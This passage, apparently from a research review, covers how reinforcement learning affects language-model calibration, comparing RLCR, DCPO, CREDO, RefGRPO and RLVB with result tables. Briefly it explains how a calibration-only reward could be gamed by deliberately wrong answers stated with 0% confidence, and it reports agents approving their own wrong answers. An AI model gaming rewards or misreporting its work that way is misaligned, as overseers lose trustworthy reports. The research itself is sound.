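The clearest sign that correctness-only training harms calibration comes from tasks on which the model did not train. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had been through no reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO on HotpotQA questions, removing some or all of the passages needed to answer many of them. One copy earned a reward for correctness alone. Another also stated its confidence and earned

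R = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second term is the answer's Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence gets −0.81. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

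p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of success, p. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for stating 90% and 0.20 for stating 100%. Because a model that states its true chance receives p² on average, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

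With a reward for calibration alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. RLCR also rewards correctness, so this strategy earns 0, the least an honest model can earn on average. Not every measure of calibration would prevent the problem. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, and would do better to answer wrongly on purpose with 0% confidence.

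The next table compares the models on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions of other kinds.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, correctness-only training lowered the calibration error because the model became much more accurate. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose. In both cases, calibration error and accuracy add up to almost exactly 1 after training, compared with about 0.93 before, and the AUROC is at chance. These results are consistent with the model claiming about 100% confidence on nearly every question.

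Part of this harm may come from how the researchers asked for confidence, since correctness-only training never required the model to state it. When they told that model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, its error on the other sets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the untrained model's. The RLCR model's error was 0.26 without written analysis and 0.21 with it, so the reward had a larger effect than the prompt.

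A separate model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers did nearly as well as RLCR, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere, but it required running a second model of the same size. When the RLCR-trained model gave several different answers to one question, its confidence in them still often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar tasks.

### The disputed cost in accuracy

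Damani and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and 0.2 in a similar experiment on mathematics. Ma and colleagues report a larger drop, with their Qwen3-8B averaging 60.4% after GRPO and 56.5% after RLCR. But only the RLCR model had to state its confidence during that test. When the GRPO model had to do so too, it averaged 57.4%. On that fairer comparison, RLCR lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points on average, though it still lowered it by 7.2 on AIME 2024.

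Ma and colleagues argue that some conflict between training for right solutions and correcting overconfidence is unavoidable. Their proof assumes that confidence is tied to the model's probabilities for whole solutions, and that solutions with higher confidence tend to be right more often. Making the right solutions more likely then raises the model's average confidence, but correcting overconfidence requires lowering it. Confidence stated as a number is less constrained, because the model can learn to write "60%" instead of "90%" after the same solution.

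RLCR might reduce accuracy for a more practical reason. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in all four attempts and states a confidence of 90% in three of them and 30% in the fourth. The rewards are 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.51. The fourth attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, and GRPO applies this penalty to every token in the attempt, including those in the correct reasoning.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, avoids this by calculating separate advantages for the solution tokens and the confidence tokens. The first is based on whether the solution is correct, and the second on how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target mixes the attempt's own outcome with the success rate of its group. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. When the researchers merged the two signals again, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

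A weakness of DCPO's confidence reward is that it uses the absolute difference from the target instead of the squared difference. If the target were only the attempt's own outcome, a model that was right 70% of the time would get the most reward by claiming 100% confidence. Including the group's success rate in the target reduces this problem.

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison at three model sizes. The table shows accuracy in mathematics from one training run each.

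| Model | GRPO | RLCR | DCPO | CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0% | 49.4% | 50.1% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 66.3% | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 68.2% | 71.5% | 75.3% |

RLCR did worse than GRPO only with the largest model. Over three runs with that model, RLCR scored 2.4 points lower than GRPO in mathematics and 2.8 lower in programming, while DCPO scored 1.6 higher in mathematics and 0.5 lower in programming. A model can therefore become better calibrated without losing accuracy, and whether it loses any seems to depend on the model and on how the training combines the two rewards.

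CREDO, Fan and colleagues' own method, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses their relative probability as the confidence instead of having the model write a number. Written numbers tend to cluster on a few values. In programming, for instance, DCPO's model gave its highest value to about half its answers, so no threshold could separate the better ones among them. A relative probability can take any value, and training can adjust it directly, without trying different numbers to see which get more reward.

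CREDO also makes the model learn more from attempts whose outcome differed from its confidence, such as a failure it had rated as a likely success. Without this feature, the 8B model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 75.3% to 72.1%. Accurate confidence may therefore help a model learn to solve problems by identifying the results it can learn most from.

### Judging a query after seeing its result

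The models discussed so far judged their answers without outside evidence. Zhu's database agents mark their answers right or wrong after seeing the query results. They can revise the query over up to six turns, and the last mark counts as the final judgment. Seeing the results would presumably help agents judge themselves more accurately.

Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a small bonus to the outcome reward when the final mark agrees with the outcome. The bonus is 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and then drops to zero, so that the last third of training rewards only the task outcome.

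Suppose a group contains one attempt of each possible kind. With the outcome reward alone, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. With the bonus, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, marked right | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Right, marked wrong | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
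| Wrong, marked wrong | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, marked right | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.09 |

With the bonus, an honest report of failure scores higher than a false claim of success. Both still score below the group's average, so training makes both less likely, but it reduces the false claim more. The bonus gives honest reflection a positive relative advantage only over attempts that had the same outcome, although Zhu writes that the advantage holds whatever the outcome.

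The bonus has a much larger effect when every attempt in a group fails. Without it, the model learns nothing from such a group. If the model admits failure in one of four failed attempts, the rewards with the bonus are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and that attempt gets an advantage of +1.73. A lone success would get the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is small here. The bonus may therefore have most of its effect on problems that the model always solves or never solves.

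The table gives results for two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, averaged over five test sets. The overconfidence rate is the share of answers marked right that were wrong, and the underconfidence rate is the share of answers marked wrong that were right.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Overconfidence rate | Underconfidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 68.7% | 25.0% | 54.3% |
| 7B, GRPO | 75.1% | 22.8% | 44.4% |
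| 7B, RefGRPO | 76.5% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| 3B, before training | 57.2% | 32.8% | 18.7% |
| 3B, GRPO | 72.5% | 24.0% | 36.5% |
| 3B, RefGRPO | 72.9% | 24.8% | 2.2% |

GRPO lowered the overconfidence rate of both models, which is direct evidence that outcome reward does not always make agents more overconfident. However, much of the improvement came from higher accuracy, as noted earlier for the 3B model. Underconfidence remained common after GRPO and nearly doubled in the 3B model.

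RefGRPO almost eliminated underconfidence, but the percentages don't show how few answers this affected. Zhu also reports how often the marks agreed with the outcomes, and a combined score that gives a small credit for every answer marked wrong. These figures are enough to estimate the counts per 100 answers for the 7B model.

| Training | Wrong answers | Wrong, marked wrong | Wrong, marked right | Right, marked wrong |
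|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 8 | 23 | 4 |
| GRPO | 25 | 4 | 21 | 3 |
| RefGRPO | 24 | 1.5 | 22 | 0.2 |

(The underconfidence rates in the earlier table are averages of five separate rates, so a test set with few doubted answers counts as much as one with many.)

The 7B agent noticed about 27% of its errors before training, 15% after GRPO and 6% after RefGRPO. The number of wrong answers it approved hardly changed. RefGRPO seems to have stopped the agent from doubting correct answers mostly by making it rarely doubt any answer. The errors that remain after training may also be harder to spot, as they seemed to be for the stronger terminal agents.

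The bonus worked better in a version of the task where the 3B agent wrote only one query. When Zhu kept the bonus at 0.1 throughout, at least 98.7% of the answers the agent marked wrong were wrong, compared with 76.3% after GRPO. The agent still missed most of its errors, noticing 30.2% of them, compared with 26.3% after GRPO.

More accurate self-assessments can also serve as a reward in further training. Zhu continued training a 3B agent without the correct answers, rewarding it whenever it approved its own work. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9% when the agent had first been trained with RefGRPO, but only from 68.3% to 68.8% when it had first been trained with GRPO. The GRPO agent soon approved almost everything, so almost all its attempts earned the same reward and it had no differences to learn from.

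### Predicting how a long task will end

An agent on a long task needs to know whether its attempt is going wrong while there is still time to change course. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, its confidence that the current attempt would eventually succeed. The agent made six attempts at each household task in ALFWorld. The final outcome Y, 1 for success and 0 for failure, then served to score the confidence c from every step of the attempt:

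r = 1 − (c − Y)²

This method turns the Brier score into a reward. It scores each step, even a wrong one early on, by the attempt's final outcome, so nobody has to judge whether each action was correct. Each step's advantage is the sum of a term for the attempt's success and a term for the accuracy of the confidence.

Training lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the share of tasks completed. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each with a term that kept the confidence values from bunching together. Over the first three steps of an attempt, the AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10. A control agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format gained 0.02, which could be chance.

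Most of the improvement came from the agent recognizing, as early as the first step, which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. A developer could therefore use the agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person, but the agent could seldom use it to detect that a particular attempt had gone wrong, which self-correction requires.

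Measurements that mix early and late steps can exaggerate an agent's foresight. In a separate experiment on recorded trajectories from TextWorld, a text adventure game, training raised the AUROC from 0.578 to 0.722. But a formula using only step number and output length reached 0.855, probably because failing attempts run longer. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the agent's AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.479 before training. The agent had therefore learned something about the task itself, but less than the first comparison suggests.

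### Acting on a stated belief

An agent can also state an accurate belief and then ignore it. Untrained versions of Sin and colleagues' agents often listed several possible answers and gave one of them anyway. Reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB) addresses this with a program called the teacher. The teacher starts from the simulator's exact probability for each answer, looks ahead to work out the value of each possible action, and turns these values into probabilities. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to its action.

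In the cups game, when two possible cups are left, lifting another cup earns a reward of about 0, while naming either one earns −7.42. The agent tries several turns from this point, and training compares them with each other. A sensible early step therefore isn't penalized for a bad final guess, whereas under GRPO it can be.

The next table shows how the attempts of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, ended across all three benchmarks. The researchers counted the evidence as sufficient when it made some answer at least 95% likely or, in a set of simulated kitchen tasks, when the agent had seen everything the task required.

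| Training | Right, enough evidence | Right, too early | Wrong, too early | Wrong, enough evidence | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 11.5% | 74.8% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| GRPO | 9.3% | 11.5% | 77.1% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| RLVB | 36.1% | 8.0% | 32.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Before training, 87% of this model's answers came too early, compared with 89% after GRPO and 45% after RLVB. GRPO also left the share almost unchanged in the 8B model and lowered it slightly in the third model. So in these games, outcome reward neither created the habit of answering early nor removed it. One reason is that by the end of training, every attempt failed in 19% to 53% of GRPO's groups, and those groups provided no training signal.

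RLVB also raised accuracy on the kitchen tasks, which the models never trained on. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy there rose from 28.4% to 61.2%. A simpler remedy was to use a scaffold to prompt the untrained agent to check its evidence before accepting its first answer. This raised accuracy by 6 to 11 points on the kitchen tasks but by less than 2 elsewhere.

RLVB rewards only the agent's action, although training also reinforces the list of possible answers that the agent writes before acting. Sin and colleagues tried rewarding the list too. When they rewarded Qwen3-VL-4B only for an accurate list, its accuracy on new games of the kinds it had trained on was 24.6%, compared with 24.5% for the untrained model when it wrote a list. On the kitchen tasks, its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Rewarding both the list and the action made the lists more accurate for two of the three models, but didn't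 raise any model's accuracy.

When trained with both rewards, Qwen3-VL-4B relied too heavily on its list. When the list named one answer, the model gave that answer 95% of the time, even if the evidence still allowed others, compared with 32% when trained with the reward for actions alone. In this experiment, the agent learned when to stop looking from training on the decision to stop, not from training to describe its uncertainty.

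The trained agents still often misread evidence that should settle the question. Wrong answers given with enough evidence rose from 2–4% of attempts to 10–15%, partly because the agents now have enough evidence more often.

Rechecking seldom corrects these misreadings. When its list first narrows to one answer, the agent often takes one more step, usually to test that answer. In the cups game, Qwen3-VL-4B lifted the cup it had just named in 46 of 48 such steps, which is a good test because an empty cup would refute the answer. Yet when the model listed a wrong answer, it repeated that answer in its next list 66% of the time. The agent sought the right evidence but failed to take it in, a confirmation-style error that better timing can't prevent.

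The agents also keep going when further steps are useless. In Minesweeper, Qwen3-VL-4B ended 81 games without answering, and in 44 of them its last ten turns uncovered nothing new. The reward contributes to this because it penalizes an early answer heavily and a wasted step very little. A developer could adjust that balance, but the method would still need a simulator that calculates exactly what the evidence implies, and few real programming or research tasks have one.
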